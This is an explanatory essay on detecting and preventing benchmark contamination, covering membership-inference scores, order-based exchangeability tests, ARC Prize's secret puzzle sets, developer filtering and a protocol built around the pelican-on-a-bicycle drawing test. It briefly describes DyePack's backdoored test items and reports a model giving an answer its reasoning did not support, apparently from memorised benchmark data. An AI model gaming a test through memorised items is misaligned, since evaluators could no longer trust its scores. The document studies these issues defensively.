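Suppose an evaluator scores ten tokens from the SVG code for a pelican's beak. Tag names are easy to predict, so the two least probable tokens are likely to be coordinates. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05, the score is (ln 0.02 + ln 0.05)/2, or about −3.5. A model that had memorised the file might give them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, for a score of about −0.8.

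Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, adjust each token's score for how predictable that position was. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) writes the adjusted score as:

```
score(x_i) = (log p(x_i | x_1 … x_(i−1)) − μ) / σ
```

μ is the average log probability of the next token, weighted by the model's own probabilities, and σ is the standard deviation. The method then averages the lowest K% of these scores. A log probability of −3 is normal for a coordinate that could have been almost any number. If μ is −3.5 and σ is 1 there, the score is +0.5. The same log probability for a tag name is a real surprise, and with μ at −0.3 and σ at 0.8 the score is −3.4. Min-K% would treat the two tokens alike.

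Researchers usually measure such detectors by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. Shi and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.72 for Min-K% on Wikipedia articles about events. But the seen articles dated from before 2017 and the unseen ones from 2023 onwards. *Pandora's White-Box* (2024) suggests that the unseen articles may look improbable because they are newer, rather than because the model has not memorised them.

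MIMIR is a harder collection, which *Gap-K%* (2026) describes as having minimal differences between the seen and unseen texts. On MIMIR, Zhang and colleagues report AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.59 for their own method, depending on model size. These scores are far too low to establish whether a developer trained on one particular file.

*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) gives AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58 for Min-K% on Wikipedia text and 0.74 to 0.83 on GitHub code. SVG files are code, so such detectors might work better on them than on prose. However, public code contains many repeated passages, which models remember more easily, whereas the coordinates in one person's pelican drawing may appear nowhere else.

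### The published order of the items

A benchmark file lists its items in some order, and for most benchmarks any other order would do equally well. A model that has never seen the file should have no preference. If it finds the published order more probable than shuffled ones, it has probably trained on that file. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into an exchangeability test:

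```
p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1)
```

Suppose an evaluator makes 99 shuffled copies, and the model assigns a higher probability to three of them than to the published order. The published order then ranks fourth out of 100, and the p-value is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. If it ranked first, the p-value would be 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 shuffles.

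Very low p-values would require a very large number of shuffles, and the model might assign higher probability to some orders for reasons unrelated to memory, such as similar items being next to each other. The researchers therefore also developed a version that splits the file into parts. For each part, it subtracts the average log probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. A t-test then checks whether the average difference is above zero, so there is no fixed lowest p-value.

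To check the method, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, inserting each set between one and 100 times. The method missed all three sets that appeared once and detected all seven that appeared ten or more times. In further runs, it became reliable at about four copies.

The method has a better guarantee against false alarms than Min-K%, provided the published order was arbitrary. It can detect only a model that learned the items together, in order, and nearly word for word. It could miss a few questions quoted on a forum, or a reworded copy of the whole set.

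### False signals in an audit of medical benchmarks

*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, June 2026) tested four detectors on open models that answer questions about medical images. It also included BLIP-2, a general-purpose model with no documented training on medical questions, as an outside control. A detector that flags BLIP-2 is probably responding to something other than leaked medical items.

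Two detectors failed this check on SLAKE-En, a set of 1,061 questions about scans and X-rays. One compares a model's Min-K%++ score on each question with the median of the other models' scores. It flagged two of the four models, CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision, because about 24% of their scores were unusually high, above the threshold of 5%. The other checks whether the 25 easiest questions for each model overlap. CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision had exactly the same 25, when fewer than one shared question would be expected by chance.

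BLIP-2 had unusually high scores on 20% of the questions, and its 25 easiest questions were the same as the other two models'. This weakened what had looked like strong evidence that those two models had trained on the same leaked questions.

Xu and colleagues attribute the false signal to differences in the spread of the models' scores. Suppose a clean model's score is a multiplier times the easiness of the question, and that the four models' multipliers are 1, 1, 3 and 3. For a model with a multiplier of 3, the median of the other three is 1, so it leads by twice the question's easiness without having memorised anything. That lead is large on a very easy question, such as one with a yes-or-no answer. Adding another model with a multiplier of 3 raises the median to 2 and halves the lead. The largest lead in the real data similarly fell from about 3,400 to 1,700 when BLIP-2 joined the comparison.

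A third detector searches 1.85 million figures from medical papers for near-matches to the test images. It flagged 19.8% of SLAKE-En's images with one image-matching model and 4.2% with a stricter one, but none of 2,000 paintings or 2,000 ordinary photographs. The researchers examined all 20 distinct images behind these matches and found at most one duplicate. The others were the same kind of scan from the same angle but of different patients, so the detector had mostly found images from similar sources to the published figures. The tested models didn't assign noticeably higher probabilities to the correct answers for questions about the flagged images.

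The exchangeability test gave the most promising results. On PathVQA, a pathology set, it flagged LLaVA-OneVision with a p-value of 0.002, but it also flagged BLIP-2, an outside control, with a p-value of 0.0016. This is probably because PathVQA groups questions by slide, so their order isn't arbitrary. On SLAKE-En, the test flagged Qwen2.5-VL and neither of two outside models. On a public copy of OmniMedVQA, it flagged all five medical and general models but not BLIP-2.

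The OmniMedVQA result, which Xu and colleagues regard as their strongest evidence of leaked text, is weaker than it looks. BLIP-2's p-value there was 1.000, so nearly every shuffle scored at least as high as the published order. If the order were arbitrary, that would be about as unlikely as a p-value near zero, so the order probably has a pattern that affects BLIP-2 in the opposite direction. The audit also shuffles saved scores for separate questions, whereas Oren and colleagues have the model process each shuffled file. A run of easy questions could therefore affect the result even for a model that had never seen the benchmark.

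The audit's advice differs for each data set:

| Data set | Main evidence | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | No exchangeability signal; image matches at the expected false-positive rate with the stricter matcher | Prefer it as the comparatively safer test |
| SLAKE-En | Many images from similar sources; one exchangeability signal | Inspect the closely matched images or give them less weight |
| PathVQA | A signal that BLIP-2 reproduced | Treat the signal as an effect of the file's order |
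| OmniMedVQA, public copy | Signals for five models but not BLIP-2 | Treat it as contaminated for tests that depend on its text |

The OmniMedVQA advice is still sensible, because the public copy labels all its questions as training data, so a developer would have no reason to leave them out of training.

### Planted marks

Test makers can make detection easier by putting a canary string, a long random sequence that appears nowhere else, in every file of a benchmark. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it, and outsiders can ask a model to complete it. A string with 32 random hexadecimal digits has 16³² possible values, too many to guess, so if a model writes it correctly, the string was certainly in its training data.

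A model that can reproduce a test's canary string may not have seen the test, because people also quote these strings in papers and discussions. Failing to reproduce the string doesn't rule out contamination either, since people repost test questions without it, and a developer could delete it and train on the rest of the file.

A backdoored test item is harder to separate from the benchmark. DyePack, which Xu and colleagues described in 2025, mixes such items into a test set before release and flags models that respond to them. Suppose a test maker writes eight groups of questions, each containing a distinctive phrase, and for each group randomly picks one of ten answers to mark as correct. A model that trained on the file may learn to give that answer whenever the phrase appears. A model that didn't train on the file has a one-in-ten chance of favouring the chosen answer in any group, even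 if it prefers certain answers, because the test maker picked at random. Its chance of matching at least five of the eight is about 1 in 2,300.

Such items have to be in the file from the start, so they can't help with a benchmark that is already public. Oren and colleagues recommend the simpler precaution of shuffling a new benchmark before release and saying so. The random order then acts as a mark, and nobody can attribute a positive exchangeability test to how the items were grouped.

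### Memory tests for drawings

Few of these methods suit the pelican prompt, because it has no reference drawing for a model to reproduce. Min-K% and the exchangeability test also require probabilities that companies with closed models seldom reveal. The exchangeability test involves shuffling the order of test items, which is impossible with a single prompt.

The closest evidence of memorisation would be a model's drawing that closely copies a published one. As with the chest X-rays, pictures of the same subject can look very similar without being copies. Most drawings of a pelican on a bicycle, for example, show it facing right. Comparing the code behind the drawings is more informative than comparing the pictures. A long run of identical coordinates or the same odd comment would be hard to explain by chance, but a few matching numbers could be a coincidence because models often choose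 round ones.

To find out how much overlap is normal, an evaluator could collect drawings from before and after a model's release and measure the longest run of code that each shares with the model's drawings. The later files can't have been in its training data. If the longest matches were all with earlier files, the evaluator could reasonably suspect copying, and could then check whether the earlier and later files came from similar models.

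Open models allow a more precise test, based on the same logic as the exchangeability test. Willison has published pelicans drawn by older models that people can still download. An evaluator could have one of those models draw 99 more pelicans with the same prompt and settings, keep them private, and calculate the probability that a newer open model assigns to each of the 100 files. If Willison posted the first drawing he got, his file differs from the rest only in having been published. If the newer model ranked his file first, the p-value would be 0.01, and repeating the test with 20 published files would reveal even a modest tendency to rank published files higher. Such a result would show that the model had trained on Willison's pelicans, but not that they had improved its drawing, since most of the early ones were bad.

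## Keeping a visual test out of training, and replacing it

Proving that a model has trained on a test is so hard that preventing the training looks more attractive. Test makers can keep the items secret, developers can filter them out of their training data, and evaluators can replace a test before training on it raises scores much. These measures help against training on copied items, but much less against a developer who trains a model on the same kind of task.

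### ARC Prize's secret puzzles

ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation that François Chollet and Mike Knoop started in 2024, keeps some of the ARC grid puzzles secret and publishes its rules for doing so. It sorts the puzzles by who can see them:

| Set | Who can see the puzzles | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research and practice |
| Semi-Private | ARC Prize and the companies whose models it tests | Scores for commercial models |
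| Private | A few trusted people | Final scores in ARC Prize's competition |

The Semi-Private and Private sets of ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, have 120 puzzles each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026).

The Semi-Private set exists because nobody outside Google or OpenAI can download Gemini or GPT. To test one of these models, ARC Prize has to send every puzzle to the company's servers, where the company could keep a copy. The request doesn't include the solution, but that is little protection, since the company could pay ordinary people to solve the puzzles. A drawing prompt is even more exposed because it is the whole test item, with no solution left out of the request.

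ARC Prize therefore requires each company to agree not to retain the data. It also turns off web search during its tests, because searching for a puzzle could leak it. Outsiders can't check whether a company keeps its agreement, and ARC Prize concedes that some puzzles may leak over time.

Entries tested on the Private set run without internet access, according to the competition rules (ARC Prize, 2025). This keeps the puzzles away from AI companies, but it also rules out models that run only on a company's servers, so evaluators can't use the best-protected puzzles to test GPT, Claude or Gemini. Evaluators who only want to compare open models don't have this problem, since they can run those models on their own computers.

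ARC Prize also checks for leaks by comparing scores on Public and Semi-Private puzzles. A model that has memorised Public puzzles should score higher on those. If the gap narrows over the years, the Semi-Private puzzles may have leaked too, but the gap also narrows when models can solve nearly all the puzzles.

Noise also makes scores on two sets of puzzles hard to compare. ARC Prize accepts an open-source entry's ARC-AGI-2 score only if its Public and Semi-Private scores are within 3 points of each other. For a system that solves 77% of puzzles, the standard error of its score on 120 puzzles is about 3.8 points. If the puzzles were random draws from one large pool, an uncontaminated system would fail this check more than 40% of the time. ARC Prize tried to match the two sets in difficulty, which should help, but 120 puzzles are still too few for such a narrow range.

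### How long the secret sets lasted

At the end of 2025, the best competition entry solved 24% of the Private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% in ARC Prize's own tests. Both figures are now far out of date. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, scored 77% on the Semi-Private set of ARC-AGI-2 and 98% on the Semi-Private set of the older ARC-AGI-1 (thezvi, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*). In December 2026, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that four teams had passed 85% on the Private set and Yi-Chia Chen's winning system had reached 91.25%.

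Chen's score probably didn't come from leaked answers, because the puzzles were private and his system can run offline. His system can solve new puzzles of this kind, but keeping the puzzles secret doesn't show how much of that ability carries over to other kinds.

ARC Prize plans to release a new version roughly every year, so that scores depend on puzzles few people have seen. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, changed the format completely. An agent has to play unfamiliar games without being told the rules or the goal. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The same model had scored in the mid-60s on ARC-AGI-2.

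The games also require exploration and planning, so this drop doesn't prove that the ARC-AGI-2 score failed to reflect real ability. But knowledge from training did interfere with play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that kept explaining the new games in terms of old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban.

The new format stayed hard for about six months. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Semi-Private games in a run that cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's published policy limits a run to $10,000.

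Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's harness. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. OpenAI's also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the whole 37-point difference to the harness. Keeping a test secret doesn't prevent such differences, so an evaluator also has to fix the test conditions and publish them.

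### A colour code that nobody supplied

ARC Prize's software gives a language model each grid as rows of digits from 0 to 9. People see the grid as coloured squares, with green for 3 and magenta for 6. The software's prompt doesn't include the name ARC or the colours.

In late 2025, ARC Prize (2025) found this in the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Both digits match ARC's colour code. A model that knew the ten colours but not their digits would match both correctly by chance only once in 90 tries. Gemini had almost certainly learned the code from material about ARC, and it had recognised the puzzles from their format alone.

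Chollet and colleagues conclude that models now overfit to ARC "accidentally or intentionally". They can't tell which, or how much the overfitting raises the scores.

ARC Prize publishes hundreds of puzzles so that people can train on them. An ordinary web crawl would collect these, along with papers and code that name the colours, so the colour code is not evidence that any secret puzzle leaked. It still matters because the secret puzzles resemble the public ones. A model that has practised on thousands of public puzzles, or on imitations of them, will be better at the secret ones without having seen any. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition, openly relied on large amounts of synthetic data.

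Such practice also defeats ARC Prize's check for leaks, since it can raise Public and Semi-Private scores together. An evaluator could replace the digits with unfamiliar symbols, which would leave most of the rules the same, to estimate how much a model depends on recognising the format. If one model's score fell much further than those of models with little ARC training, the model was probably getting help from the familiar format.

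CompressARC, a competition entry by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, avoids contamination by having no earlier training. It starts from random numbers for each puzzle and learns only from that puzzle's examples. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. A system can therefore reach these scores without contamination, but CompressARC is far too small to show how Gemini would score if it had not seen the puzzles in training.

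### FrontierMath and the holder of a secret test

Outsiders can't inspect a secret test, so they have to trust whoever holds it. The dispute over FrontierMath shows how that trust can fail even if nobody trains on the items.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems that Epoch AI had kept unpublished. Most people, including some of the mathematicians who had written problems, learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing this sooner. It also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI would keep a separate set from OpenAI to check scores independently.

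No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. But the agreement covered training, and a company that can run the problems whenever it likes can also use them to compare versions of a model and release the one that does best. Its rivals can't do the same, and readers of the published scores can't estimate the advantage.

Access to FrontierMath's problems became less important once models could solve problems that nobody had solved before, because those have no existing solution to leak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. Drawing tests have no equivalent of an open problem, because any illustrator can draw a good pelican on a bicycle.

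ARC Prize tries to earn trust by naming its donors, which include AI companies, and giving them no access to the secret puzzles. Staff with a stake in a company take no part in decisions about testing it. Three outside academics review the methods, but not each result. ARC Prize can withdraw a company's scores and ban it from further tests if it concludes that the company targeted the secret sets. These rules are sensible, but readers have to trust that ARC Prize follows them.

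### Filtering by the developer

Only a developer can search its own training data and remove a test that has already become public. Anthropic described its procedure in the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5. It removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. For longer test items, it split each text into overlapping runs of 20 tokens and removed any document that shared more than 40% of them with a benchmark. It also removed documents with known canary strings.

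None of these three filters would catch a page about the pelican test. The test has one item and no reference answer, so no page could contain five pairs. The prompt is about 10 tokens by OpenAI's count, too short to contain a run of 20. Willison's posts don't carry a canary string.

A developer could easily filter its training data for the phrase "pelican riding a bicycle". This would remove most blog posts and forum threads about the test, and little data would be lost because they are a tiny part of the web. The filter would miss SVG files without captions, pages in Chinese, and variants such as a flamingo on a unicycle. For visual question sets, a text filter would also miss test photographs that appear without their questions. Finding those requires an image search like the one Ramos and colleagues ran, which missed most altered copies in its own trial.

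Filtering also covers only the data a company chooses to check. A company that searches only web pages will miss drawings bought from a contractor and prompts used in reinforcement learning.

Even a well-known text benchmark can get past filters and into training data. In an example from Anthropic's system card, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right answer to a problem from AIME, a maths competition, through reasoning that didn't support it. Anthropic took this as a sign that some of the answers had survived the filters. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI got models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to reproduce parts of that benchmark, so whatever filtering the three companies did had not removed all of it.

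### Replacing the prompt by hand

If a prompt has become too famous, its author can write another. Willison (2025) did this on 18 November in *Trying out Gemini 3 Pro with audio transcription*, because the pelican test was "beginning to feel a little bit too basic". The new, longer prompt asks for a California brown pelican in breeding plumage, with a large pouch and visible feathers, clearly pedalling a bicycle that has spokes and a correctly shaped frame.

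Most of these requirements are either met or not, so the longer prompt is easier to score than the original. The models of the time also differed in how well they handled it. Gemini 3 Pro included every requested feature, though Willison found the result a bit abstract. GPT-5.1 drew a "dumpy little fellow", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew the bicycle incorrectly and put the bird in a very awkward position. None of the drawings reflected the fact that a California brown pelican isn't brown.

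Willison published the prompt, the drawings, his criticisms and a photograph of the real bird in the same post, so anyone who wanted to train for the new test had everything they needed on its first day. He had little choice but to publish the prompt, because readers can't judge a drawing without knowing what he asked for.

Willison said he planned to use the longer prompt from then on, but a year later his comparison grids still used the short one. Unlike any replacement, the short prompt has two years of old drawings to compare against. When Willison put four generations of GLM pelicans side by side, the change in style was obvious. A new prompt would have needed new drawings from every old model, and companies often withdraw old models.

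In November 2026 Willison added a very different test, the Yonkers robot prompt, which asks for a 3D animation built on OpenStreetMap data. He tried it first on Claude Fable 5.2 and a day later on Gemini 4 Carbon, remarking that Gemini's pelicans had "all been great for a while now".

The robot prompt is better protected against simple copying than the pelican. A model has to obtain real map data, turn part of a city into a machine and make it move convincingly, so copying one good file would not be enough. But the test costs more to run and is harder to judge. Gemini needed a second request before it produced a page that worked on its own, and an evaluator would have to decide whether to count that against it. Willison published results for five models within about ten days. If laboratories pay attention to the prompt, it will stop being a useful test, as the pelican did.

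An evaluator can keep some continuity by running the old and new tests on the same models for a while. ARC Prize has done this with the first two versions of ARC-AGI. One Gemini model scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 77% on ARC-AGI-2, which gives readers an idea of how much harder the newer puzzles are. One pair of scores isn't enough to convert between the tests, because the gap will differ from model to model. With a dozen models, an evaluator could at least see whether the two tests rank them in the same order.

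### Prompts from a generator

A program can write new prompts faster than any person. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DynT2I-Eval*, built one for image generators, so that every round of testing can use prompts that didn't exist before. It works like this:

1. The researchers start with nearly 15,000 long descriptions of photographs. They split each into six parts: the subject, a logical constraint (such as a number or a position), the environment, the lighting, the camera angle and the medium.
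2. They sort the parts and keep subjects that are easy to recognise in a picture. This leaves 9,155 subjects and tens of thousands of constraints.
3. For each new prompt, the program picks one of four difficulty levels with equal probability. Easy prompts involve attributes or actions, such as a red hat or a sleeping dog. Medium prompts can also involve counting or a short piece of text. Hard prompts put more weight on spatial relations, and a separate level asks for long text.
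4. The program draws a subject, a constraint that suits the level, and one supporting detail.
5. A language model turns these parts into a natural prompt and writes a checklist of four to six questions about visible facts.

One hard prompt describes a recycling bin with a round blue lid and the word "recycle" in white letters, to the left of a flower bed. The checklist has separate items for the bin's position, the lid and the word.

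For easy prompts, the program has 9,155 subjects and 9,343 constraints. Wang and colleagues' total of 3.4 trillion combinations implies about 40,000 supporting details. Some combinations don't make sense, such as a prompt for a statue with a label on its chest about "demitasse cups and saucers". A silly scene can still be a fair test if the checklist is clear, as with the pelican.

A judge model uses the checklist to compare two generators' pictures for the same prompt. It makes each comparison twice, swapping the order of the pictures the second time, in case it favours whichever comes first. In a check of 150 comparisons, its verdict (first picture, second picture or tie) matched a human's 85% of the time. A new generator's rank typically settles after about 450 pictures.

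#### What fresh prompts prevent

Wang and colleagues tested whether tuning for one set of prompts improves results on another. They generated four sets of 500 prompts, tried 26 settings of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the first set, and kept the best. By one of the two scoring methods, that setting ranked only 23rd, 21st and 22nd out of 26 on the other three sets.

This is good evidence that fresh prompts remove the advantage of a lucky choice. If 26 settings are about equally good, most of the winner's lead on any one set of prompts is due to chance, much like the lead of the highest-scoring of ten identical models. But the researchers changed only the settings used to produce pictures. They didn't train a model on the generator's prompts, as a determined developer would.

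*Flow-GRPO* raised an image generator's GenEval score by 32 points by training it on other prompts from GenEval's own scripts. The generator would have had nearly the same advantage on a new set of test prompts from those scripts.

The same goes for drawings of animals on vehicles. A list of 100 animals, 50 vehicles and 20 settings gives 100 × 50 × 20 = 100,000 prompts. An evaluator using 80 per round could run 1,250 rounds without repeating one. If a developer got hold of the lists and trained a model on 2,000 random combinations, a new test prompt would have only a 2% chance of being among them. But the model would have trained on each animal about 20 times, each vehicle about 40 times and each setting about 100 times.

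The evaluator can make this harder by keeping some of the words secret. If 20 of the animals and 10 of the vehicles never appear in public, they give 20 × 10 × 20 = 4,000 prompts in which both the animal and the vehicle are new. Choosing the secret words at random should make these prompts about as hard as the others on average, so a model that does much worse on them has probably practised the public words. A model that does equally well can draw animals on vehicles in general, but it may still be bad at other subjects, such as floor plans. Testing for that would require the generator to produce prompts for unrelated scenes too, like Gally's.

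#### Questions written for each picture

*DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) has a similar name, but it judges pictures and doesn't write prompts for models to draw. It uses two small vision-language models, trained to write new questions for each prompt and picture. One group of questions comes from the prompt and checks whether the picture matches it. For the other group, the judge lists the objects in the picture and how they relate, then writes questions about whether each object and relationship looks right. It marks every answer from 1 to 5, and the two groups count equally towards the final score.

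Questions based on the picture could be useful for a prompt as short as the pelican one. A checklist based on the prompt alone can cover little more than whether a pelican is riding a bicycle, but these questions could also cover whether the bicycle's frame reaches the back wheel. For pictures with up to five objects, the larger of the two models generates about 14 questions on visual quality.

On a set of GenEval pictures, the larger DynEval model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, compared with 0.48 for GenEval's original detector and 0.60 for a version of GenEval 2's scorer. The DynEval model still disagrees with people fairly often. Marjit and colleagues trained it on the judgements of a larger Qwen model, so it may share that model's mistakes. They tested it on the output of image generators, so an evaluator would have to check it against human ratings of SVG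 drawings before using it to score them.

DynEval would let an evaluator score scenes nobody had thought of before, which is necessary for a test that generates new prompts. But it doesn't keep those prompts out of training. A developer could even use DynEval as the scorer in reinforcement learning, and the developer's model would then learn to draw whatever DynEval scores highly.

### A protocol for a small evaluator

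One person with a modest budget can combine several of these defences. The version below is for SVG drawings, but most of it would also work for image generators.

1. **Keep one public prompt for display.** The pelican is fine for this. Ask each model for ten drawings and show all of them, or a randomly chosen one. Don't use them to rank models.

2. **Write secret neighbouring prompts for the comparison.** Draw 80 at random from private lists of animals and vehicles, and add 20 unrelated scenes, such as icons and floor plans. Write a short checklist for each before seeing any drawings. A model that leads on the animals but not on the other scenes may have had special practice.

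3. **Commit to the list.** Put the prompts and checklists in one file and publish its hash, a short code that anyone can calculate from the file and that changes if someone edits it. When the prompts become public, readers can check that they are the original ones. A hash can't prove that the evaluator showed the file to nobody, but it does stop them from dropping prompts that a favourite model failed.

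4. **Fix the conditions.** Use the same wording, effort level and harness for every model where possible, with web search off. Choose a service that promises not to retain requests, if there is one. Decide in advance what to do when a model returns nothing. At its highest effort level, Claude Fable 5.2 used 128,000 tokens on Willison's pelican without producing a picture. Counting that as a loss is reasonable, provided the rule is the same for everyone.

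5. **Collect enough drawings.** With one drawing from each model for each of the 80 animal prompts, a model that truly wins 65% of pairings will show a statistically significant lead nearly 80% of the time. Smaller differences need more prompts. Going by Willison's costs for a single pelican, 80 drawings from GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $9 at high effort and $71 at the maximum.

6. **Score blind.** Turn every SVG file into a picture of the same size, so that comments in the code don't give the model away. Show two drawings of the same prompt in random order to someone who doesn't know which models made them. At 15 seconds a pair, 80 pairs take 20 minutes. A judge model can do the rest if it agrees well enough with people on a sample, and it should see each pair in both orders. Blinding is never perfect, because a regular viewer may recognise a company's style.

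7. **Include old models as a reference.** Download two open models and run them on every new list. If a new model beats one of them in 70% of pairings this spring, and another does so in 85% next autumn, the second is probably better even though the prompts have changed. Once new models win nearly every time, add a stronger reference and run it alongside the old one for a round.

8. **Set a retirement date.** Six months is a reasonable limit for prompts that have gone to companies' servers, since ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to 62.7% in about that time. Retire the list sooner if the best models all satisfy nearly every checklist. Then publish the prompts, drawings and scores, and switch to a new list.

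An evaluator can still run the retired prompts alongside fresh ones on later models. If one company's new model has improved much more on the published prompts than on the fresh ones, and other companies' models show no such gap, that company has probably trained on the published prompts.
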